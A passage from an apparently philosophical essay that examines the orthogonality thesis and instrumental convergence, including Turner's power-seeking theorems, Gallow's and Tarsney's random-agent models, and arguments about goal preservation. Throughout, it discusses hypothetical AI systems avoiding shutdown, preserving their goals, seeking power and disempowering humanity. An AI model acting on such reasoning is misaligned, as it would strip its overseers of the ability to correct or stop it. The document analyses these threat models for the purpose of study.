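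If an agent has reason to take the means to a goal only when the goal is worth pursuing, and paperclips aren't worth making, then a paperclip maximiser has no reason to buy wire. It could still be good at choosing wire, just as a murderer with no reason to buy poison may still buy an effective one. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis requires only this skill at choosing means to a goal.

Korsgaard also defends a stronger idea, dating back to Immanuel Kant, that anyone who acts on a consistent policy is thereby ethical. Petersen calls this highly controversial and cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply that there could be a thoroughly consistent Caligula, a tyrant who always acts to cause as much suffering as possible.

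Other philosophers think people reason about ends by making vague ones specific. Two friends who want a good evening out, for example, have to decide what would count as one before they can look for somewhere to go. This view is called specificationism, and Petersen names papers by Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins as key sources for it. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Kolnai the more extreme view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. How to make paperclips would then be an ordinary factual question. Yudkowsky describes it that way too, but Kolnai would add that an agent that only answers such questions hasn't done any practical reasoning.

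It isn't obvious how anyone could learn a terminal goal. If a paperclip maximiser changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He proposes judging goals by coherence, meaning how well an agent's ends and beliefs fit together, which he considers too formal a standard to be a goal itself. His example is Dickens's miser Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer over money. Even if Scrooge always wanted happiness, that goal is so vague that finding a better means to it is hard to distinguish from deciding what it consists of.

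A believer who wants to be close to God has a lot of this work to do. If she could be a hermit or a missionary, she has to decide whether closeness means contemplation, obedience or service, and how much other people's closeness matters compared with her own. She may think about this for years, drawing on scripture and the example of people she admires.

"Maximise paperclips" is vague as well, as Petersen points out. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that couldn't hold any paper, or clips in a computer simulation. Yudkowsky's formula for the maximiser's utility doesn't define a paperclip. These questions make little difference to the choice between malaria nets, a religious mission and a paperclip factory, since almost any definition covers the factory's thousand ordinary clips. They matter much more for an agent that can reshape the world. If something counts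 as a paperclip only when it has some chance of holding paper for somebody, the agent has to leave some paper and some people in existence.

An agent could also act while still unsure what its goal means. Bostrom discusses a design, based on work by Daniel Dewey, that gives each candidate utility function a probability of being the right one and maximises the weighted average. Suppose the agent can make either a million clips too small to hold paper or a thousand ordinary ones, and let q be the probability that only usable clips count. The tiny clips have an expected value of (1 − q) × 1,000,000, while the ordinary ones are worth 1,000 either way. The agent makes the ordinary clips only if q is above 0.999.

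But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If we rescale each candidate so that the plan it favours is worth 1, the agent makes the ordinary clips whenever q is above about a half. The agent's beliefs about which goal is right don't determine how to weigh the candidates against each other, so a designer has to choose a rule for that too.

Petersen argues that an agent that worked out its goal by seeking coherence would probably become ethical. To carry out plans, it has to cooperate with its future selves. Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, so it will treat both as successors that carry on its goals. It will also see that its designers aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own. An agent told to make paperclips will therefore consider its designers' intentions when it decides what counts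 as a paperclip, and will settle on useful ones. The designers in turn carry on other people's goals, so the agent will end up looking for a goal that fits with everybody's. Petersen thinks this is plausibly ethical reasoning.

An agent's reason for helping its successors probably doesn't extend to its designers. A paperclip maximiser helps its successors because they will make paperclips, but that gives it no reason to do what its designers intended. Similarly, people know that evolution shaped them to leave descendants, yet many decide not to have children.

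Petersen gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. His argument combines five claims that he finds in Bostrom's work with one of his own. If the six claims were independent and each were 82 per cent likely, the chance that all of them were true would be about 30 per cent. He also admits that the argument may not cover a goal simple enough to program directly, such as making as many clips as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size.

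### Minds that mix knowledge and values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the minds we know of don't separate what they want from what they know. When an animal tastes a bitter berry, it detects probable poison and spits the berry out in a single reaction, before the poison can kill it. Organisms have evolved a huge variety of such reactions, and Heylighen thinks that these, rather than a single utility function, guide behaviour.

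He says much the same about large language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text. They absorb values along with knowledge, because people wrote the text and mostly wrote what their readers would find acceptable. If someone asked such a model for a system to maximise paperclip production, it might look into new materials, but Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero. (He allows a possible exception for a model that has read about Bostrom's example.)

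A mind that judged everything by one goal would, he argues, have far too much to consider. If an answer is 500 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are

$$10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$$

possible answers, and no computer could score them all. Values learned from experience help a mind to pick out the few that are worth considering. Heylighen concludes that forcing a machine to maximise a single quantity would make it less intelligent.

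This is a good argument against an agent that scores every option, but it applies whatever the agent's goal is. A machine whose only goal was human welfare couldn't score 10^2000 answers either. Both machines would need shortcuts, and many shortcuts are useful for almost any purpose. Knowing that wire is cheaper in bulk helps a paperclip maximiser as much as a stationer. Chess programs have only the goal of winning, and they play better than any human without examining every possible game. Heylighen accepts that computing power greatly improves performance at well-structured tasks such as chess, but thinks the open world is different. Yet even there, a man obsessed with money can use all his evolved reactions to get rich.

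The argument about language models also proves less than Heylighen claims. A model that can continue a crime novel must have learned something about how murderers plan, as well as how most authors judge them. Although it learned both from the same texts, someone might still be able to get it to use what it learned about planning without the moral judgments.

### Competition between goals

Selection might act directly on machines' goals. The post *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. It argues that an AI that spends resources on paperclips will eventually lose to rivals that don't.

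*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, accepts that a paperclip maximiser could exist. But it argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, the winners will tend to be those whose goals are closely tied to becoming more intelligent, keeping options open and understanding the world. It doesn't claim that such agents would be good for people.

Suppose that two machines start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, and the other spends part of its income on paperclips and grows by 9 per cent. After 500 years, the first is 96 times as large as the second. A far-sighted paperclip maximiser would foresee this and make no paperclips until it had beaten its rivals, so it too would grow by 10 per cent a year.

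The LessWrong post replies that keeping such a goal takes work even when the agent isn't acting on it, because the agent has to keep translating "paperclip", a human category, into new terms as its understanding of physics changes. Whether this matters depends on how much the work slows growth. If it reduced growth from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent a year, the rival would be only 5 per cent larger after 500 years, and it would take about 50,000 years to become 96 times as large.

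Selection also requires rivals, and one machine might win early and prevent any others from arising. The post treats this possibility as the crux, and argues that a machine in charge of everything would still have to think hard to stay in charge. That is a good reason for a paperclip maximiser to remain intelligent, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to stop wanting paperclips.

The post also suggests that intelligence changes goals from within, as when a primitive urge to explore the next valley grew into a wish to map the universe. This is only weak evidence that machines would struggle to keep their goals, because nobody was trying to preserve the human urge.

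### Would it keep its goal?

Bostrom argues that most agents would try to keep their goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent the goal from changing. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. If it expects 1,000 paperclips from keeping its goal and 10 from switching, it will keep its goal.

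The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so can't have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Miller and colleagues make a similar distinction. An agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false can settle the conjecture and change its behaviour without changing its utility function. Häggström admits that his answer is partly circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable terminal goal, which the realist denies.

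Bargaining can give even a pure paperclip maximiser a reason to switch. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine reads the paperclip maximiser's code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the powerful machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the powerful machine will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of a mountain. The paperclip maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips. (Häggström notes that the threat might not work on an agent whose decision theory protects it against blackmail.)

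The paperclip maximiser that rewrote itself to reassure its programmers took on their wishes as a goal. An agent could instead make keeping its promises a terminal goal. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that promises a woman called Alice a reward if she treats it well. Suppose good treatment adds 10 to the machine's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. If the machine visibly rewrites itself so that breaking a promise subtracts 5, it will give the reward, because losing 3 is better than losing 5. Alice can see this, so she treats it well, and the machine gains 7 by its original standard.

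People often keep promises to protect their reputations, and a machine could do the same. But Miller and colleagues point out that a machine that can rewrite itself has less to lose by cheating, because it could win back trust later by rewriting itself again. Others would therefore trust its reputation less.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question Bostrom's argument even when there is nobody to bargain with. They claim that dropping a goal is not itself a failure to take the means that an agent's goals require. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, so she misses none while she has the goal. By Tuesday she no longer has it, so she isn't failing to pursue a goal of hers when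 she turns down the slice.

Critics reply that she made her mistake on Monday night. A simplified version of another example from the paper shows why. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. If she doesn't press it, she fails to take a necessary means to a goal she has at the time. Southan and colleagues answer that instrumental rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal, as long as they will no longer have the goal when they fail.

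Which side is right depends on how an agent judges the future. Leaving uncertainty aside, let U₀ be its utility function now, and Uₜ the one it will have at a later time t, when the world is in state sₜ. A fixed-standard agent maximises

$$\sum_t U_0(s_t)$$

and a shifting-standard agent maximises

$$\sum_t U_t(s_t)$$

If Marian judges the future by a fixed standard, she presses the button, because she wants the wall to be blue and otherwise it won't be. If her standard shifts with her goals, she might do better to change her goal to leaving the wall as it is, which would save her two days of painting. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser has a fixed standard. It counts paperclips over the lifetime of the universe, whatever it may come to want later, so it would rank giving up its goal very low.

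Southan and colleagues can still say that an agent could be skilled at choosing means without having a fixed standard. If so, Bostrom can't infer from its skill alone that it will protect its goal. But Southan and colleagues don't predict that machines will drop their goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds some bias towards preserving desires even when an agent's desires are picked at random, but this bias doesn't mean the agent must preserve them.

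If a machine's goal can change, its designers need to know which goal it might end up with. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of treating the goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could settle almost anywhere, but under the Tall Order it could settle in only one place. There could also be several such places, each attracting points that start near it. Designers would then have less freedom to choose a machine's final goal, but they could try to start the machine near an acceptable one.

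## When do agents with different goals choose the same action?

Even an agent with a firmly held terminal goal will spend much of its time pursuing other things because they help it reach that goal. Agents with quite different terminal goals may want the same means, and this is the main limit on the claim that different goals lead to different actions.

The three agents that share a budget can choose the same action. Suppose we add a fourth option to the nets, the mission and the factory: an investment that triples the budget with probability 0.5 and otherwise loses it. Suppose also that each agent can achieve three times as much with three times the money.

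| Agent | Best project now | Investing first |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare agent | 10 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| God agent | 10 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| Paperclip maximiser | 1,000 | 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,500 |

All three rank the investment first. An onlooker who saw them invest couldn't tell which of them cared about malaria. Their goals lead them to choose differently only if the investment succeeds and they have to decide what to buy.

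The agents may make the same choices for a long time before they spend the money. If the same investment is offered ten times, investing every time multiplies the expected result by 1.5 each time, or by about 58 in all, so all three agents would invest all ten times. The chance that they would have any money left at the end is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise they would have nothing to spend, so nobody would find out what they wanted the money for.

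The agreement is fragile, though, because with these odds investing is worthwhile only if the tripled budget achieves more than twice as much as the original one. If the welfare agent starts with the villages that need nets most, the extra money would go to villages that need them less, and the tripled budget might save only 18 people. Investing would then save 9 people on average, so the welfare agent would buy nets straight away.

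A side effect that matters to only one agent can also end the agreement. Suppose the investment is in a casino that will lead six people away from God, whether or not it makes money. The God agent now values investing at 15 − 6 = 9, which is less than the mission's 10, so it funds the mission while the other two agents still invest. It would still have invested if the casino led fewer than five people away.

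### Means that suit many ends

To support his thesis of instrumental convergence, Bostrom lists five things that he thinks are useful for a wide range of terminal goals and situations: survival, keeping one's goals, improving one's own intelligence, better technology and more resources. He argues that an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it is still around to pursue it, so even a machine that placed no value on its own existence would have a reason to protect itself. Bostrom thinks survival matters less for software that can copy itself, as long as some copy carries on with the same goal.

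The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008, in *The Basic AI Drives*. Bostrom quotes him as using "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge that the agent has to resist. For example, almost anyone with plans for the future has a reason to fill in their tax return, but we wouldn't normally call that a drive.

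Philosophers argued that people with different goals can have reason to want the same things long before anyone applied the idea to machines, and they usually drew optimistic conclusions from it. Sharadin gives several examples in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. John Rawls based a theory of justice partly on "primary goods", which people have reason to want whatever else they want. On a common reading of Immanuel Kant, everyone sometimes needs help, whatever their goals, so everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help each other.

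Kant's argument applies to agents too weak to manage alone, but Bostrom is worried about an agent strong enough to do so. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as this led to more digits, and destroy them once it expected that to produce more.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Bostrom infers from the usefulness of these things that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law, so he wouldn't do it even if he could get away with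 it.

Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks in acquiring wealth and technology, and so would be more willing to acquire them. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks would be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. His answer is only partly convincing. Whatever an agent's goal is, getting rich takes time it could spend on that goal, and a more capable agent would need less time. But greater ability wouldn't make the God agent consider the casino any less harmful.

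It is also surprisingly hard to define what it means for an action to promote a goal. One suggestion is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing is the only way for him to get the job, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Doing A rather than B promotes goal G if

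$$P(G \mid A) > P(G \mid B)$$

The claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is then incomplete without a stated alternative. If the alternative is to acquire no resources at all, the claim is plausible but not very worrying, because few agents will face that choice. Sharadin compares it to learning that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison. That reason would be alarming only if Brett were likely to have nothing else to eat. If the alternative is to acquire moderate resources, the claim would be worrying, but Sharadin thinks it is false. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner store, for example, a million dollars would make him no more likely to get it than one dollar would.

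This is a good point about goals that an agent can finish. It doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is never complete because more steel means more paperclips. The same is true of our welfare agent and God agent, as long as there are more people to save or convert. Even someone who wanted gum might find a second dollar useful in case he dropped the first, though each further dollar would help him less, and soon another wouldn't be worth picking up. Sharadin thinks that if there are reasons to acquire extreme resources whatever one's goal is, they will usually be extremely weak. So whether an agent would want moderate or vast resources depends on whether its goal has an upper limit, and the orthogonality thesis allows both kinds of goal.

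### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, tried to turn the vague claim about "most goals" into a theorem. They worked with Markov decision processes. In their sense of the word, a state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions. They define it as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

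Here V* is the value of the best policy starting from state s, and E averages over the reward functions R that the agent might have. The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. An agent can have power in this sense without having power over anyone else.

Thorstad restates two of their theorems in simplified form, for agents that don't choose at random. If we can swap the labels of some pairs of states so that every possible future from state B is also a possible future from state A, then A gives the agent at least as much power as B under most reward functions.

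The other theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions. Suppose the agent can't reach either region any other way, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the other. Then under most reward functions, the action that leads to the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal. Both theorems hold for every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1.

"Most" has an unusual meaning here. For any probability distribution over finitely many reward functions, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the larger region as favour the smaller one.

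Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or carry on and then settle in one of two rooms. Suppose also that only its final state matters, and that the three possible final states are worth 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, shutting down is best in the two that make it worth 3, and carrying on is best in the other four. With nine rooms and ten different rewards, shutting down would be best in only a tenth of the orders.

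Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense if they care about the distant future almost as much as the present. This conjecture is closer to what worries people, but the paper's theorems don't establish it.

Thorstad thinks that counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. His example replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can go from any state to any other but can never leave. In every Dreamland state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states in which the agent can settle, and there are still two rooms outside, then the highest reward is in Dreamland in 10 shuffles out of 12. By the reasoning used to predict that agents would avoid shutdown, most agents should go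 to Dreamland and stay there.

Turner and colleagues could accept this, but that would imply engineers could make machines safe by offering them a Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could instead reply that a clever agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and so would value all these states about equally. But if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, it is hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

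Even if this second reply is right, some agents would still avoid shutdown. The paperclip maximiser gets no paperclips from being shut down and none from Dreamland, so it would avoid both. So would the welfare agent if it can save lives only while it is running. We can predict this without counting states because we know that their goals concern the world outside.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an imagined superintelligent agent, Sia, would choose if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He makes three assumptions: the value we expect her to place on a world is the same for every possible world, her actual value for a world is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and how much she values one world is independent of how much she values another. If she has n possible actions and we can't tell them apart, she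 has a 1/n chance of choosing each one. Gallow counts an action as a convergent means, in a weak sense, if we can give it a higher chance than 1/n.

In a single choice between two actions, neither has an advantage. Gallow proved that Sia is as likely to prefer the first to the second as the second to the first, whatever the two actions are. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, she may prefer not to interrupt her calculations to turn people into raw materials. When there are more than two actions, some can be likelier than others, but each has a chance of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25 per cent for three actions and 12.5 per cent for four. (This assumes that she can care about which action she takes as well as about its results.)

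Gallow finds three biases. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of the values of its possible results, so it tends to be moderate, and a moderate value is unlikely to be the highest of several. The size of the effect depends on

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where P_A(W) is the probability that action A leads to world W. This quantity is 1 for an action with a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds. If Sia's values follow the same bell curve for every world, an action becomes more likely to be her choice as this quantity rises. The bias can be modest: in one illustration with three actions, Gallow puts their chances at about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

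Sia also tends to prefer actions that allow her more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, she sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and she knows what they are, she should take the first only if it is her favourite of the ten. If her desires are random, she therefore waits on the first day with probability 0.9.

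The third bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will take the first prize. The same kind of counting gives a two-thirds chance that she keeps them.

But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. If Sia makes herself more intelligent, she may leave more to chance, since she can't predict what she will choose afterwards. The bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards staying alive, either. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her and gives her the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices.

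Gallow adds that an action can be more likely than the alternatives and still be very unlikely. A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

One objection is that these models leave out the actions that make resources useful. Money is useful because an agent can spend it later, so a single choice with no later decisions is a poor test of whether an agent would seek money. Gallow's longer games include later decisions, but these involve prizes and bullets, and no one can buy a factory or a thousand computers. He says he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face. So she might have no general bias towards acquiring resources but still have a strong one in the situations a powerful machine is likely to face.

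The assumption that she values every world independently causes more trouble. Let Sia face our original investment, without the casino. There are seven possible outcomes: each of the three projects at its ordinary size, each at triple size, and losing the money. Draw her value for each outcome independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Let Z be her value for losing the money, and M her value for the best of the triple-size projects. Investing is then worth (Z + M)/2 to her. The three ordinary projects are all worth less than x with probability x³, so the probability that she invests is

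$$E\left[\left(\frac{Z+M}{2}\right)^3\right] = 0.3$$

Our three agents all invest, but Sia invests only 30 per cent of the time. Even if the investment couldn't fail, she would choose it only half the time, assuming she then had to spend all the money on one project, because she is as likely to prefer one factory to three as the reverse. Real goals seldom treat similar outcomes as unrelated. Someone who likes paperclips usually prefers more of them, and we can predict this without knowing how much they like paperclips.

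Gallow could fairly reply that "more is better" is an assumption about what Sia wants, and that he set out to see what follows without such assumptions. His results are a good answer to the claim that rationality alone would make almost every agent pursue resources, but they are a much weaker guide to agents whose goals are about amounts of something.

### Ranking options by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that outcomes have independent values. He defines a random agent as one that maximises expected utility and whose utility function is drawn from a distribution with three properties. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

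Tarsney defines an agent's power as its ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. Each position gives an agent a set of gambles it could bring about, and a wider set means more power. He compares sets in four ways and works out how a random agent would choose between two positions.

| A gives more power than B because | The random agent |
|---|---|
| A offers every gamble that B does, and others besides | is more likely to choose A |
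| every gamble that B offers is strictly inside the range that A offers, so A extends it in every direction | almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers every gamble that B does and more, once we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
| B's gambles are strictly inside A's range once we relabel the outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

Tarsney uses these results to support several items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, so survival gives it all the options that death does and generally more. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent could ignore it.

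Gallow had warned that definitions like these make the usefulness of power trivial. Power is always worth having if an agent gives up nothing to get it, but so are birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to hoard candles. Tarsney replies that his results also cover power that an agent must give something up to get. If A extends B's range in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get A instead of B. If A only adds a few gambles, the agent may not want any of them, and then it won't accept any risk to get A.

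He concedes that real options are rarely related in this way, since most actions rule out something that another action would have allowed. A free gift of money is an exception, because someone with three times the budget can spend a third of it and leave the rest in the bank. Our investment is different, because an agent that takes it can no longer be sure of saving ten lives.

Relabelling can even make keeping the money the more powerful choice. If we treat every case in which no project goes ahead as the same outcome, and swap the labels of each ordinary project and its triple-size version, an agent that kept the money could do anything the investor could by tossing a coin and spending the money only if it landed heads. On Tarsney's definitions, a random agent is therefore at least as likely to keep the money as to invest it. He doesn't assume that the agent's values are independent, but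 his shuffling still makes one factory and three factories interchangeable. So a position can give an agent more power in this sense but a smaller expected budget.

Tarsney also proved that no ranking of every possible position by power could predict what random agents prefer. We can see why with three outcomes. A veto lets the agent remove any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. A boost lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

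| Agent | Utilities of the three outcomes | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto because it wants above all to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the boost because it wants the best possible chance of the one good outcome. To say which option a random agent is likely to prefer, we need to know how common each type is. Tarsney concludes that in such cases we may learn little about what an agent will do from the usefulness of power unless we know something about its goal.

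He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could have a higher expected utility, whether the agent wants vetoes or boosts. An agent that currently has little influence might take large risks to gain such power. The attraction would be much weaker in a crowded world like today's, where even the most powerful people come nowhere near absolute power and pursuing power can mean giving up a quiet life.

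Some agents might dislike seeking power in itself, as the God agent dislikes the casino. Tarsney accepts that this means no agent is certain to seek power, but he argues that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it. He would consider a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power more than enough reason to worry.

### Power over people

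An agent with more power, in Turner's sense or Tarsney's, is better able to achieve its goals, which may be harmless. Thorstad points out that the theorems are compatible with an agent that seeks the best possible position from which to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. The argument that machines will take over depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want a salary, but far fewer would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

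Gallow doesn't think a tendency to avoid shutdown establishes the stronger claim. If a machine were already trying to disempower people, this tendency would explain why they couldn't just switch it off, but not why it was trying to disempower them. An interest in keeping its options open wouldn't obviously lead a machine to disempower people either. Gallow suggests that a machine might face fewer decisions in a world without people, because other agents keep forcing new ones on it.

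Thorstad also questions whether the shuffled reward functions are relevant to any actual agent. An agent that wants to shut down maximises its own rewards, even though most shuffles of them would favour carrying on. Perhaps the worry is that it could easily have ended up with one of those shuffles. Thorstad responds with the example of meeting an old lady at a crossing, where he gives helping her a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers produces another possible set of values, but he doesn't think he only narrowly avoided having it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that favour a crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

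This is a strong objection to treating the proportion of shuffles as the probability that a trained machine will resist shutdown, because training is supposed to make some goals much more likely than others. But the comparison assumes that a machine would learn its values about as reliably as Thorstad learned his. He thinks a superintelligent machine would conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity even if its training were far from perfect. But a machine that wants only to win at Go, for example, could reach that conclusion and still not care. Experiments on language models are a better guide than counting shuffles to how far training narrows the range of goals.

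An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it.

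If each of the three agents had its own budget, they could all make the original investment without getting in each other's way. With a single budget, whoever makes the investment will also decide how to spend the proceeds. The welfare agent expects to save 15 lives if it controls the money. If the God agent controls it, the welfare agent can expect only 1.5, because the God agent will spend any winnings on the mission, which saves one life for every amount equal to the original budget. If the paperclip maximiser controls it, the welfare agent can expect none. The welfare agent should therefore be willing to sacrifice up to 13.5 lives to keep the budget away from the God agent, and up to 15 to keep it away from the paperclip maximiser, even though all three would start with the same investment.

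## How large does the difference become when agents optimise harder?

The welfare agent, the God agent and the paperclip maximiser all make the same investment and differ only in how they spend the returns. How much this difference matters may depend on how hard they optimise, meaning how many options they can search and how much they can do with the one they choose. A believer and an atheist with a hundred pounds each might well support the same charity, but if they had a galaxy each, they might use it in very different ways.

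### Agreement in ordinary cases

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come out happiest if researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries if they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries if they ask how meaningful people's lives are. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. A child who learned the word "happy" from cases like these could have picked up any of the three meanings, and the difference wouldn't matter until she had to compare countries such as Finland and Costa Rica.

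Alexander thinks moral systems are similar in everyday cases. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But taken to its limit, he says, utilitarianism means filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality means spending all our time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing songs of praise. He compares the two systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you are on, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

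One reader replied that the two extremes are much the same. Praise is worth little unless the singer means it, so a believer who wanted as much praise as possible could do without the stone cubes and simulate only the part of the singer's mind that appreciates God. A utilitarian could likewise simulate only the part of the rat that enjoys the heroin. Both would end up with a universe of simulated nervous tissue in bliss, which is fairly close to Dante's picture of heaven. On this view, believers and utilitarians differ more in what they do today, since Christians try to convert people while utilitarians try to calculate which action does the most good.

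The reply works only if bliss and praise are almost the same thing, and even then a small difference could matter a great deal. Suppose a simulated mind that only feels pleasure uses 1 unit of energy, while an equally happy mind that also knows whom it is praising uses 2. With 1,000 units, the utilitarian makes 1,000 of the simpler minds and the believer makes 500 that praise God. The utilitarian values the believer's universe half as much as her own, but the believer sees no value in hers, and a paperclip maximiser would value neither.

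### Choosing from a thousand options

Alexander's title alludes to *Why the tails come apart*, an earlier LessWrong post about how correlated quantities diverge at the extremes. The baseball pitches that leave the pitcher's hand fastest also tend to cross the plate fastest, but the fastest pitch by one measure usually isn't the fastest by the other. If we plot two correlated quantities against each other, the points form an ellipse. Its ends are rounded, so its highest point and its rightmost point are in different places.

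This alone does little damage. Suppose that two agents score the same 1,000 options, that each agent's scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and that the correlation between them is 0.9. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the second agent's score V is related to the first agent's score U by

$$V = 0.9\,U + 0.44\,E$$

where E is random noise that has nothing to do with U and averages zero. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected value of the largest of n draws from a bell curve:

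$$(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$$

With 1,000 options, the first agent's favourite averages 3.24 on its own scale and 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 on the second agent's scale. The second agent would average 3.24 if it chose for itself, so it loses a tenth of that value.

If the first agent searches a million options, the averages rise to 4.87 and 4.38. The second agent still gets a tenth less than it could have, but it is much better off than when the first agent searched only a thousand. So harder optimisation is dangerous when the correlation is negative, but imperfect correlation doesn't by itself make it so. Across the three projects, the correlation between the welfare agent and the God agent was −0.34. If that held for 1,000 options, one agent's favourite would average −1.10 for the other, which is worse than an option picked at random. With a million options, it would average −1.66.

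Extremes can also occur together more often than we would expect. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* estimates that if success in different fields were independent, about one person alive would belong to the elite in two of them, but that the real number is around 50. One success can help bring about another, as when Arnold Schwarzenegger's bodybuilding led to films and his films helped to make him governor of California. Achieving one goal can likewise help achieve another. A country that became extremely healthy might also become rich enough to build a great many churches.

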